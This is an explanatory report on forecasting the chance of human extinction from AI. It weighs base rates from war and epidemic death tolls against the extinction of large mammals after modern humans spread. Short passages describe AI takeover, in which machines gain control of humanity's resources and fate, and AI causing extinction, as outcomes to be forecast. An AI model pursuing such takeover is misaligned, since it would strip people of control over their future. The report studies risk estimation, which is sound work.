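# Species extinctions and human casualty records as rival base rates for AI risk

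## What are the two reference classes, and why do they matter?

Reference class forecasting means estimating how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. Forecasters have used it to estimate whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, and their answers differ widely depending on which past events they considered similar. Some start from the worst wars, plagues and famines on record. None of these came close to killing everyone, so extinction by AI looks very unlikely. Others start from the Neanderthals, mammoths and other species that met modern humans, a more capable newcomer. Many of those species are now extinct, which makes human extinction look like a serious possibility.

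Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the first approach. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he fitted statistical curves to six centuries of deaths in conflict and estimated an "astronomically low" yearly probability that a conflict kills everyone. He adds that only "extraordinary evidence" could raise that figure enough to give a conflict involving AI a decent chance of causing extinction. In June 2024 he also bet 10,000 euros that AI will not have killed everyone by the end of 2027, as he describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn put the chance of "doom" at about 90% once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

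Zach Freitas-Groff gives the species record a much larger role. His *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* surveys six sets of past cases that might inform a forecast about AI, and he puts the most weight on what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared. His starting probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the six sets.

Starting points matter more than usual here because later argument changes people's views so little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) put it at 0.38%. The two groups had strong incentives to persuade each other, but few people changed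 their minds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the tournament in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and suspect that such forecasts mostly reflect what people believed when they came to the subject. They also point out that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would make the risk a top priority for any society that believed it.

Most participants in that tournament wrote down speculation rather than calculations, so the gap can't be cleanly attributed to two sets of past cases. The species comparison does appear in the institute's follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger debated it. The pessimists likened superhuman AI to the arrival of an alien species, and argued that the weaker species tends to die out when a smarter one, better at claiming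 resources, appears.

### Reference class, base rate and prior

Forecasting from similar past cases works well in car insurance. An insurer pricing a policy for a new customer, Ana, has no record of how she drives, so it looks at other drivers. They are its *reference class*, the past cases a forecaster judges similar enough to inform a new one. Suppose the insurer uses all drivers in Ana's city, 5% of whom crashed last year. That 5% is the *base rate*, the frequency of the outcome within the class. If the insurer knows nothing more about Ana, 5% is also its *prior*, the probability it assigns before considering evidence specific to her. If it then learns that she has two speeding tickets, it adjusts upward from 5%.

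Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case alone. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Freitas-Groff bases his case for the method on this work, reasoning that a new problem calls for an approach that has succeeded where people could check the results, though nobody has checked it on human extinction.

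*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because humans have never gone extinct, any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. Taken literally, this would rule out learning from evidence, since a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes in. A clean record also doesn't imply zero risk, which is why insurers still charge drivers who have gone two years without a crash. Forecasters who rely on wars and plagues mostly take a more careful approach, measuring how quickly disasters become rarer as they become deadlier and extending that pattern to the death of everyone.

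### The reference class problem

Ana is also under 25, and perhaps 12 in 100 drivers under 25 crashed last year. Among people who drive her model of car, perhaps 3 in 100 did. Her prior could therefore be 5%, 12% or 3%, depending on which class we use. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing about the event itself determines which one is correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

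The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. These two conditions conflict, because a narrower class has fewer cases. Young drivers of Ana's model in Ana's city resemble her more closely than drivers in general, but if the insurer narrows the class to her street, it may contain only three drivers, too few for reliable statistics. For AI, the narrowest class, arrivals of a machine more capable than people, has no members. A forecaster has to use a wider class, and there are several to choose from. Extinction by AI would be a disaster befalling humanity, like a plague, but it would also be the loss of an established species to a newcomer, and the end of one mammal species among thousands. It would also be the effect of a new technology, and no technology has yet killed everyone.

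Political forecasters face the same problem. Tetlock's example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is the prospect in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left the euro before, but a forecaster could have classed a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the reference class problem. People usually raise the problem as an objection to the frequency view, but he finds variants of it in versions of the main rival views, including the degree-of-belief view. Someone who says "my probability is 1%" still has to explain which similarities to past cases should guide that belief. Hájek proposes that a probability is always relative to some condition,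 so Ana has one probability as a city driver and another as a young driver. This removes the contradiction, but he concedes that it leaves open which of the two she should act on.

Insurers can manage the problem because they insure many people like Ana. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for any individual case. Human extinction is an individual case, and critics of the method say that argument about it therefore ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favourite examples. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but does not think it defeats the method, because some classes are more plausible than others and it is useful to know which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

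### The two arguments

In this report, the *casualty class* is the set of human wars, epidemics and famines, measured by how many people they killed. The *displacement class* is the set of species that met a more capable newcomer, measured by how many died out.

1. The prior for an unprecedented event should come from the record of the past events most like it.
2. A catastrophe caused by AI would be most like the wars, epidemics and famines that have struck humanity before.
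3. No such event on record came near to killing everyone, and the deadlier the event, the rarer it has been. (In Grilo's data, the worst year of conflict between 1400 and 2000 killed just under 1% of the people then alive.)
4. Extending that pattern to the death of everyone gives a very low probability.
5. Therefore the prior for extinction by AI is very low, and only very strong evidence specific to AI should raise it far.

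The argument from the displacement class begins with the same premise.

1. The prior for an unprecedented event should come from the record of the past events most like it.
2. The arrival of AI more capable than people would be most like the arrival of a more capable species among established ones.
3. When such species arrived, above all modern humans, a substantial share of the established species died out.
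4. People would stand where those established species stood.
5. Therefore the prior for extinction by AI is substantial, and it takes evidence specific to AI to bring it down.

Someone who accepts the first premise of either argument can still reject the second, by denying the likeness, or the third, by disputing the record. The fourth premise of each is also substantive. In the casualty argument, it assumes that a pattern among survivable disasters continues to hold for one that nobody survives. In the displacement argument, it turns a share of species into a probability for one particular species, as though humanity were drawn at random from the species that met a newcomer.

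### What each class counts

Even if every premise is granted, the two results are not directly comparable because they are in different units. The casualty class describes events in the history of one species, humans, which survived them all. Its basic figure is the *death fraction*, the share of the world's population killed in a single event or year. The displacement class describes many species, and its basic figure is the share of them that disappeared, often over thousands of years, after a newcomer arrived.

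Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, examines both reference classes in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. He also reports that about 34% of mammal species died out between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is the yearly chance of such a disaster and the second is the total share of species lost over 40,000 years. If those losses were spread evenly over the period, each species faced a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per year.

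An invented example shows how to convert the two records to a common measure. An island has human inhabitants and, at first, 20 species of bird. About once a century, a storm kills at least 5% of the people. Rats once came ashore from a ship, and 2,000 years later 10 of the bird species were gone. The two records can be compared by using each to estimate the chance that a whole group, meaning all the islanders or all the birds of one given species, dies out within a century.

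The birds' extinction risk per century depends on when the species died out. If each species faced the same risk *p* in each of the 20 centuries, then (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.5, and *p* is about 3.4%. If all ten species died out in the first century, the risk was 50% in that century and zero afterwards.

The islanders' 5% is a share of people, and no storm has killed all of them. To estimate the chance of one that would, a forecaster must assume how fast storms become rarer as they become deadlier. A storm that kills everyone is 20 times as deadly as one that kills 5%. If it is also 20 times as rare, the chance of one in a given century is about 5%. If rarity grows with the cube of deadliness, it is 8,000 times as rare, and the chance is about 0.01%.

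| Record | Raw figure | Assumption | Chance of dying out within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | 5% of people, once a century | Rarity grows in step with deadliness | about 5% |
| Storms | 5% of people, once a century | Rarity grows with the cube of deadliness | about 0.01% |
| Rats | 10 of 20 species | Losses fell evenly over 2,000 years | about 3.4% |
| Rats | 10 of 20 species | All losses fell in the first century | 50% |

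Based on the raw figures, the birds appear to have faced ten times the islanders' risk. After conversion, the islanders' risk may be slightly higher than the birds' or several thousand times lower, depending on the assumptions.

The birds' figure also assumes that the rats have arrived. Likewise, the displacement class gives a probability of extinction *given* that a more capable AI arrives, whereas Grilo's figure is a risk per calendar year. To compare them, a forecaster must first multiply the displacement figure by the chance that such an AI arrives in the period being forecast. The time scales may also differ, since humans took millennia to spread over the continents and software may act far faster. Freitas-Groff gives separate estimates for the first ten years after superhuman AI appears, for the first fifty, and for all time. For the two shorter periods, he uses estimates of computing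 speed to try to work out how much human history an AI would fit into them. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it makes an estimate drawn from the historical record depend on a speculative number.

### Extinction, collapse and takeover

The outcome must be defined as well as the unit. *Extinction* means that no people remain. In a *population collapse*, most people die but the survivors may recover. An article in Scientific American suggests that a few thousand survivors could eventually recover. On similar grounds, it argues that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic but would probably leave some people alive. In a world of about 8 billion people, a disaster that spared 8,000 would kill 99.9999% of them and still not cause extinction.

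*Takeover* means that AI gains control of most resources or decisions, whether or not people survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way. His comparison fits takeover because gorillas have lost control of their future but are not extinct.

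Common usage blurs these outcomes. When people in the AI industry estimate "p(doom)", some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Colbourn's 90% was a figure for doom, and Grilo replied that he doubted extinction was anywhere near that likely. The academic term *existential risk* is broad too. Its usual definition, given in ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

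The two classes cover these outcomes unequally. Death fractions measure collapse directly and extinction only by extrapolation. They miss takeover altogether, because a conquest that ended a nation's independence but killed few people would hardly register. The displacement class has examples of both extinction and takeover, though Steinhardt warns that a species can also drop out of the fossil record by gradually evolving into another, which few would call a catastrophe. For this class, Freitas-Groff counts the species that died out separately from the land and other resources that humans took over. Across all his classes, his priors for AI control of resources are well above those for extinction.

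## What does the record of wars and plagues imply about extinction?

Most of the disagreement about the base rate that casualty records imply comes from extrapolating past disasters to one that kills everyone. Depending on the curve and the data, the estimated yearly chance of extinction can be zero, 1 in 16 trillion or nearly 1 in 1,000.

### Counting the worst disasters

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt built a dataset from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He divided each event's deaths by the world population when it began, and kept the 85 events that killed at least 0.1%. He then picked out those that killed at least 1% in less than a decade, a time limit that excludes slower disasters such as the Mongol conquests.

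*Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt's draft of the same essay, lists the 17 events that passed: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. The Black Death was the deadliest, killing 27.2% of the world's people between 1346 and 1353, and the Plague of Justinian in the 540s killed 14.9%. Steinhardt bases his rate of about 0.02 a year on the 11 events that began after 1500. The deadliest of those 11 was the Second World War, which killed 3.1%.

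For deadlier disasters, Steinhardt uses the rule that the frequency of events killing at least a share *r* of humanity is proportional to 1/*r*. A disaster ten times as deadly is then ten times as rare, so one that kills at least 10% should happen about 0.002 times a year, or once in five centuries. This figure comes from the rule rather than a count, since no event after 1500 killed 10%. The rule fits the full set of 17 events well, predicting 1.7 that killed at least 10%, compared with the actual two. It fits the 11 events since 1500 less well, because about half of them should have killed at least 2%, but only the Second World War and the Spanish flu did. With so few events, that could be luck, or very deadly disasters could be rarer than the rule implies.

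Steinhardt stops at 10%. Extending his rule to 100% is simple arithmetic, though he does not do it himself:

0.02 × (1% ÷ 100%) = 0.0002 a year, or about 1% in 50 years.

A 1% chance within 50 years is far from "astronomically low". The casualty argument therefore requires evidence that disasters become rarer faster than 1/*r* as the share of people killed approaches 100%, not just evidence that past disasters spared most people.

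There is some evidence of this among smaller events. The rule predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1%, but Steinhardt counted only 0.08. He suggests that historians may have missed some smaller events, or that the true curve may be lognormal, falling more and more steeply as deaths rise. If it is lognormal, the 1% figure is too high. Missing records, however, would make the figure too low. Steinhardt thinks it very likely that many earlier disasters went unreported, because his counts jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even the counts for famines jump, though better farming should have made famines rarer.

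### Extending the curve for wars

Grilo used narrower data and a more elaborate method. He took the number of combatants who died in wars each year from 1816 to 2014, as recorded in the academic dataset Correlates of War, and divided it by the world population. In the worst year, 0.150% of the population died in combat. His central assumption was that as many civilians died as combatants, which brings the total to about 0.3%. A year of war that killed everyone would be more than 300 times as deadly.

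He then fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years. A *power law*, in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor, gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction a year, close to the 0.02% from extending Steinhardt's rule (also a power law). A *generalised Pareto distribution*, a family of curves that can have a maximum, gave exactly zero, because the best-fitting version had a maximum below 100%. Grilo's preferred estimate was the median from the 100 best-fitting curves, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about once in 16 trillion years.

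By his measure, these curves fit the data almost equally well. The power law explained 99.7% of the variation and the generalised Pareto 99.8%. Altogether, 102 curves explained at least 99.7% of the variation, and they implied yearly probabilities of extinction ranging from zero to 15.7%.

Data fix a curve's shape only over the range they cover, so curves that agree there can differ greatly beyond it. Suppose that wars kill at least 0.01% of humanity in one year out of 10, and at least 0.1% in one year out of 100. The three invented curves below all match those two facts. Each time the share of humanity killed rises tenfold, the probability on the power law falls by a factor of 10. On the bending curve, it falls by a factor of 10, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000. The capped curve follows the power law up to 5% and gives anything worse a probability of zero.

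| Share killed in a year | Power law | Bending curve | Capped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.01% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| At least 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| At least 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 0 |

A century of records would probably contain no year above 1%, so we couldn't use it to determine which curve was right. Yet extinction is a million times as likely under the power law as under the bending curve.

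Grilo's real data have the same gap. The annual values he fitted cover a tenfold range, from 0.0153% to 0.150%, and he had to extend the curves several hundredfold beyond it. They come from only about 20 years, 12 of them during the two world wars.

Estimates of how often very deadly wars occur depend heavily on the curve chosen, because a few wars are so much larger than the rest. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) puts battle deaths in the Second World War at 16.6 million, about 2,100 times the median for wars between states. Under the power law it reports for the larger wars, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. If that continued indefinitely, a war with at least 8 billion battle deaths would be only about 26 times as rare as one at least as deadly as the Second World War.

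Averages are also unreliable when a curve is this flat. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains that they may never stabilize, however many wars one observes, and that long random swings can look like trends. The relative calm since the 1950s is therefore weak evidence that huge wars have become less likely.

### Clauset's objections and Grilo's replies

Grilo argued that the curve for wars bends downward among the deadliest events, so a power law exaggerates the risk of extinction. Aaron Clauset, who has worked on statistics of this kind for about 20 years, replied that the shape of the curve at the extreme end is unreliable because it depends on so few events. Even when a power law is correct, a sample from it will often appear to bend downward by chance.

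Grilo accepted this but still counted the bend as some evidence. He added that the curve must eventually fall faster than a power law, because a power law assigns some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. He argued that this prior knowledge should count for more if the data are noisy.

The probability of losing more than 100% of the population must be zero, but that doesn't show that the curve starts to fall steeply at 1% or 10%, as Grilo's argument requires. A power law that held all the way to 100% and then stopped would also satisfy the limit, and it would still give a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

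Clauset also objected to the measure of fit, because a high score does not show that a curve suits data with a few enormous values. He recommended testing which curves are statistically plausible, then combining the plausible ones while allowing for uncertainty about their exact shape. Grilo replied that he had no strong reason to favour particular curves, so he took the median.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of the median. If one of the curves is right and we don't know which, we would usually average their probabilities, weighted by how plausible each curve is. A few curves with high probabilities can then dominate the result. In Grilo's later study of conflicts from 1400 to 2000, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the median across curves was zero and the unweighted mean was 0.592% a year. Grilo objects that very low estimates barely affect a mean, and that some of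 the high ones are absurd. A risk of 5.02% a year, near the top of his range, would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving those six centuries. That is a good reason to discard the 5% estimate, but not the power law's 0.0122% a year, which gives about a 93% chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

A mathematical argument for the generalised Pareto, the curve that gave zero, comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. The theory implies that the far end of most distributions approaches this shape. Clauset pointed out that this holds only in the limit of infinitely many wars, and nobody knows how close the actual record is to that limit. Grilo answered that the power law is open to similar doubts. He also conceded that he had fitted the curves to the logarithms of the death fractions, which need not follow a generalised Pareto.

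Clauset questioned whether wars centuries apart can count as draws from the same distribution. Grilo thought this mattered for predicting how long humanity would last, but not for estimating the risk next year. Grilo's reply works only if next year resembles the past, and nuclear weapons are some reason to doubt that. Overall, Clauset said the calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo agreed that his estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but defended them as a reason to doubt confident claims of high risk.

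### How much of the record to use

In the later study, Grilo put more weight on a different test, in which he fitted only power laws but varied how many of the 601 years he included. Using the deadliest 48% gave a yearly risk of about 0.012%. Using only years in which at least 0.1% of humanity was killed gave about 0.001%, and using only the deadliest 32 years gave 9 × 10⁻¹². Grilo trusts the last result most because the worst years are closest to the event he wants to predict, and he considers 32 of them enough.

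The 32 observations may include far fewer independent ones. In Grilo's figures, the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). If most of the 32 come from that one war, the steep fall beyond them mainly reflects how bad its worst years were, and is weak evidence of how often worse wars occur.

The ranking also depends on a guess about how many deaths are missing from older records, which omit many conflicts. Grilo asked Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, what share of deaths the records include. Brecke suggested about 3% to 5% in 1400, rising to 90% by 1900, and warned that this was "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without a correction for the missing deaths, the worst years fall in the two world wars.

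### Epidemics

Grilo reached a different conclusion when he applied the same method to epidemics from 1500 to 2023. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (2024), he answered "possibly". He estimated a yearly risk of 0.0823%, or about 4% over 50 years, using only years in which disease killed at least 1.31% of humanity. The estimate became astronomically low only when he used just the two worst years, which he considered too few to rely on. Anyone who cites casualty records as proof of a tiny risk is relying more on wars than on plagues.

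The epidemic figures are probably too high, however. Grilo reused the correction for missing records from his study of conflicts, which multiplies the deaths recorded for 1520 by about 16, to 10.3% of humanity. The corrected deaths for the six worst years, all between 1519 and 1548, add up to about half the world's population, but the epidemics struck mainly the Americas, where far less than half of humanity lived. Steinhardt puts the deaths from the two main epidemics at 1.3% and 1.7% of the world's population. A reader who had studied the same data also told Grilo that a power law with a cut-off fitted well and made extreme pandemics much less likely. On the other hand, the figures start in 1500 and so leave out the Black Death.

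Grilo guesses that the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion a year. He reaches this figure by setting aside much of his own extrapolation, because he thinks the epidemics of the 1500s happened in conditions that no longer exist.

### What has limited past death tolls

Grilo departs from his curve because of how diseases kill. Where we have no data, this kind of knowledge may help us work out whether the curve bends before 100%, and why.

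A pathogen needs living hosts. As people die or become immune, each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the disease, and the outbreak shrinks once each case causes less than one new case on average. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives this as the reason new diseases rarely wipe out a species. Predators that depend on one kind of prey face a similar limit. Pathogens can escape it if they stay infectious for a long time outside a host, or if they live in another species and keep spilling over. Plague can do this because rodents carry it, yet most of humanity survived the Black Death.

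Wars have stopped short of extinction mostly for a different reason, which is that the people fighting them want something that requires survivors. A government that goes to war for land, tribute or security needs its own people alive to enjoy them, and often wants the enemy's labour or surrender too. Even a genocidal army intends to outlive its victims. By some estimates, the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 killed more than half of Paraguay's people, but only about 5% of the combined population of the four countries involved.

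A war's size may also limit its further growth. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more people, and that the largest wars become too complicated to manage. They found that the 13 largest international wars followed a different curve from the full set, as one would expect if such limits exist, though 13 is a small sample.

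Nineteenth-century armies also lacked the means to kill everyone, and nuclear and biological weapons have weakened that limit. Grilo replies that weapons improved throughout the period from 1400 to 2000, while the share of humanity killed each year drifted slightly down. This is a fair point about gradual improvement, but the period contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so it can't show how many people such a war would kill. Grilo relies on a separate estimate for nuclear war, based on its effects, which puts the risk of extinction at about 1 in 2 billion a year.

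Distance also protected people from the Black Death, which could not reach the Americas or Australia because no ships connected them to Europe and Asia. The same isolation left Indigenous Americans without resistance to European diseases, which killed more of them than war did during colonisation. This is unlikely to happen again, since no large population is now so cut off from everyone else's diseases, but frequent travel would also let a new pathogen reach almost everyone. The remaining protection comes mostly from small, remote communities. They have too few people to change the share of humanity killed by much, but their survival could decide whether a disaster ends in extinction.

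The limits on death tolls in past wars and plagues depended on what was doing the killing. Germs need hosts, soldiers want to go home, and ships can only carry a disease where they sail. Anyone who uses a curve fitted to past deaths to predict the toll of a new danger assumes that similar limits will apply, even if the new danger lacks the features that produced them.

### Could anyone have recorded an extinction?

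People can only compile a record of disasters if none of them killed everyone. Our record would therefore contain no human extinction whether the true risk was high or low, so critics conclude that the absence of one is no evidence about the risk. Thomas describes the general form of this argument in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, which is that observers will always find that their own past was lucky, however often such catastrophes occur.

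Grilo replies that survivors could still record disasters short of extinction, such as a war that killed 10% or 50% of humanity, and his data contain no such war. He suggests that if extinction were a serious yearly risk, we should see some near misses.

We can use Steinhardt's rule to test how strong this reply is. Under 1/*r*, there should be nine disasters that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity for every one that kills everybody. If the risk of extinction were 1% a year, we would expect about 47 of these near misses since 1500, and Steinhardt lists none. Their absence rules out a risk that high, at least from dangers that follow the rule. But if the risk were 0.02% a year, we would expect only about one near miss, with a roughly 40% chance of seeing none. The lack of near misses therefore gives us almost no reason to prefer 1 in 16 trillion to 1 in 5,000.

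Written records cover only a small part of human history. Steinhardt mentions one possible near-extinction from before writing, the Toba catastrophe, in which the human population may have fallen by 97%, perhaps because of a supervolcano. Researchers dispute whether the collapse happened. The lifespans of earlier human species provide another check over much longer periods.

In the reply, Grilo also assumes that dangers capable of causing extinction also cause near misses. This is reasonable for wars, which come in every size, but some dangers may cause few smaller disasters. Asteroids have killed almost nobody in the past 200 years, and a curve fitted to those deaths would be useless for estimating the risk of an impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. We know about that danger from craters and telescopes. When a reader raised the comparison, Grilo agreed that extrapolation becomes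 less reliable the further it goes beyond the data, but argued that war deaths come much closer to extinction than recorded asteroid deaths do.

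## How many large animals died out when humans arrived, and why?

About half of all large land mammal species have died out since modern humans began to spread across the world, and people probably caused most of the losses. This record is the main evidence for the displacement class. The share lost was high only among large animals, though, and fewer than one in 20 mammal species of all sizes died out.

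### Losses by body size

Researchers call large animals *megafauna*, and many set the threshold at about 44 kg, roughly the weight of a sheep. In *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (2008), Barnosky counted more than 350 mammal species above that weight before the extinctions and 183 afterwards, not including humans. About half of the species and two thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared. The figure for genera is higher because the lost genera contained fewer species on average than the surviving ones.

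*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for land mammals of every size over the last 129,000 years, excluding humans and species that lived only on islands. Most of the extinctions came in the last 50,000 years.

| Adult weight | Species | Died out | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 kg | 3,705 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 1–22 kg | 784 | 25 | 3% |
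| 22–45 kg | 86 | 18 | 21% |
| 45–100 kg | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| 100–500 kg | 119 | 65 | 55% |
| 500–1,000 kg | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 48 | 40 | 83% |

Of the 292 species weighing 45 kg or more, 151 (52%) died out, which is consistent with Barnosky's figure of half. Across all sizes, 221 of 4,867 species (4.5%) died out.

Steinhardt's figure of 34% must be the share of large and medium-sized mammals that died out, as Freitas-Groff describes it. Steinhardt applies it to all mammals in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, but if that were right, the table would show about 1,650 extinct species instead of 221. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) puts the loss at about a third for species of 9 kg and over, so the 34% probably covers roughly that group.

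The correction weakens Steinhardt's comparison with the normal extinction rate. He estimates from the fossil record that about 4% of species would normally die out in 40,000 years. The original figure of 34% was far above that, but the corrected 4.5% is barely above it, even though it covers a longer period. Some small species may be missing from the count because their bones survive less well, but on the evidence we have, only the larger mammals died out at an unusual rate. The correction also lowers the yearly risk for all mammals over those 40,000 years, from about 1 in 100,000 per species to about 1 in a million.

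### Losses by continent

Losses varied as much by continent as by body size. In the table below, the genus figures and dates come from Barnosky, and the figures for all mammal species come from Svenning and colleagues. Both sources count an animal as lost if it died out on a continent, even if it survived elsewhere, as horses did after disappearing from North America.

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | All mammal species lost | Main losses (years ago) |
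|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 88% | 12% | 50,000–40,000 |
| South America | 83% | 5% | 12,000–8,000 |
| North America | 72% | 7% | 13,500–11,500 |
| Eurasia | 35% | 4% | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 |
| Africa | 21% | 3% | Few, and poorly dated |

Newer evidence suggests the American losses took place over a longer period. Svenning and colleagues date the first losses to roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and the last to 7,000 to 5,000 years ago. Islands mostly lost their large animals even later. Madagascar's giant flightless elephant birds died out about 1,000 years ago, and New Zealand's moas about 600 years ago.

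### People or climate?

Scholars have argued about the cause for more than 200 years. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) systematically reviews 360 papers on the subject. Of these, 23% named people as the main cause, 23% named climate, 20% named both, and a third gave no main cause. Opinion partly follows the writer's field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favoured people as the cause and 17% favoured climate, while in Quaternary science, the study of the last 2.6 million years, 31% favoured climate and 15% favoured people.

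The evidence that people caused the extinctions is stronger than the even split among papers suggests. Most of the papers cover a single region, and the climate changed so often that a researcher who looks at one place over a short period can easily find a cold or dry spell near the time of an extinction. Studies of the whole world overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to people, as do nearly all studies of islands.

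One reason to doubt the climate explanation is that large animals had already survived many similar changes. Ice ages have occurred about every 100,000 years for the last million years, and some were colder than the most recent one. Elephants and their relatives lived through all of these changes, in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, but vanished from both continents by about 10,000 years ago. Earlier climate changes did cause extinctions in groups such as trees and shellfish, but they did not kill off large animals disproportionately.

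The dates also follow the spread of people more closely than they follow the climate. In Australia, extinctions increased within a few thousand years of people's arrival about 50,000 years ago, when there was no unusual climate change. Extinctions soon followed on nearly every island that people reached. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic Ocean for thousands of years after the ice age ended. The great majority of the extinct species above 100 kg lived in temperate or tropical places, and many ate a wide range of plants, so most were not cold-weather animals that could not cope with warming. Horses did well in North America when people brought them back, so the continent had not become unsuitable for them.

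Africa and South America went through similar amounts of climate change, but South America lost four times as large a share of its genera of large animals. The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, and so had time to adapt to being hunted, though nobody is sure how they adapted. Alternatively, older human species may have already killed off the most vulnerable African species, or diseases may have kept the number of people in Africa low. Only the first explanation implies that long exposure to humans made animals safer.

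The evidence that climate caused extinctions is stronger in the far north. Barnosky notes that the first extinctions in Alaska and the Yukon came as the climate cooled, before many people lived there. According to his dates, people had reached South America by 14,600 years ago, but its large animals began to die out only when the climate warmed about 11,000 years ago. He concludes that people and climate combined to cause the extinctions.

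### Two studies with opposite conclusions

*Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* tests both explanations worldwide. Its statistical models predict how severe the extinctions were in each place and how strongly they fell on larger species. Some models used the presence and migrations of modern humans and earlier human species, and others used changes in climate over the last 120,000 years. Every model that included human factors did better than every model based on climate alone.

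This agrees with an earlier global study by Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), which mapped the losses of mammals of 10 kg and over country by country and found that their severity depended strongly on the history of human settlement. The two results are not fully independent, because Svenning co-wrote the 2014 study and his research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark also produced the later one. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012), which covers five landmasses, reached a more mixed conclusion. The models that best explained the pattern of extinctions combined human arrival with climate.

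Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, looked only at North America. They used radiocarbon dates to roughly estimate population sizes, since a larger population leaves more remains to date. They then used a Bayesian regression, which allows for uncertainty, to test whether the number of large animals followed temperature or the number of people. They consistently found that large animals became scarcer when temperatures fell, and that their numbers matched changes in climate better than human population growth. Stewart says in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Climate Change Likely Drove the Extinction of North America’s Largest Animals* that the animals seem to have increased as the continent warmed about 14,700 years ago. The trend changed about 12,900 years ago,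 at the start of a sharp cold period called the Younger Dryas, and extinctions followed soon afterwards.

Other evidence contradicts that sequence. Some fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, so their spores in lake mud give a separate estimate of how many animals lived nearby. In eastern North America, the spores had become scarce before the Younger Dryas began. The radiocarbon study tests only whether animals declined as the human population grew, but a small population of hunters that never grew could still wipe out a slow-breeding species. Specialised big-game hunters appear in central North America at about the same time as the cold, so dates alone can't easily separate the two causes there.

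People were probably the main cause of the extinctions in most of the world, because climate does not explain why so many large animals died out in the last ice age but not in earlier ones. It is still unclear how much climate contributed, especially in northern Eurasia. This affects the base rate less than one might expect, because even if climate alone caused half of the losses, people would still have wiped out about a quarter of all large mammal species.

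### How a few hunters can wipe out a species

Large mammals have long pregnancies and few young, and they take years to mature. *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*, a study of Asian megafauna, gives this slow breeding as one reason hunting and habitat loss affect them so badly.

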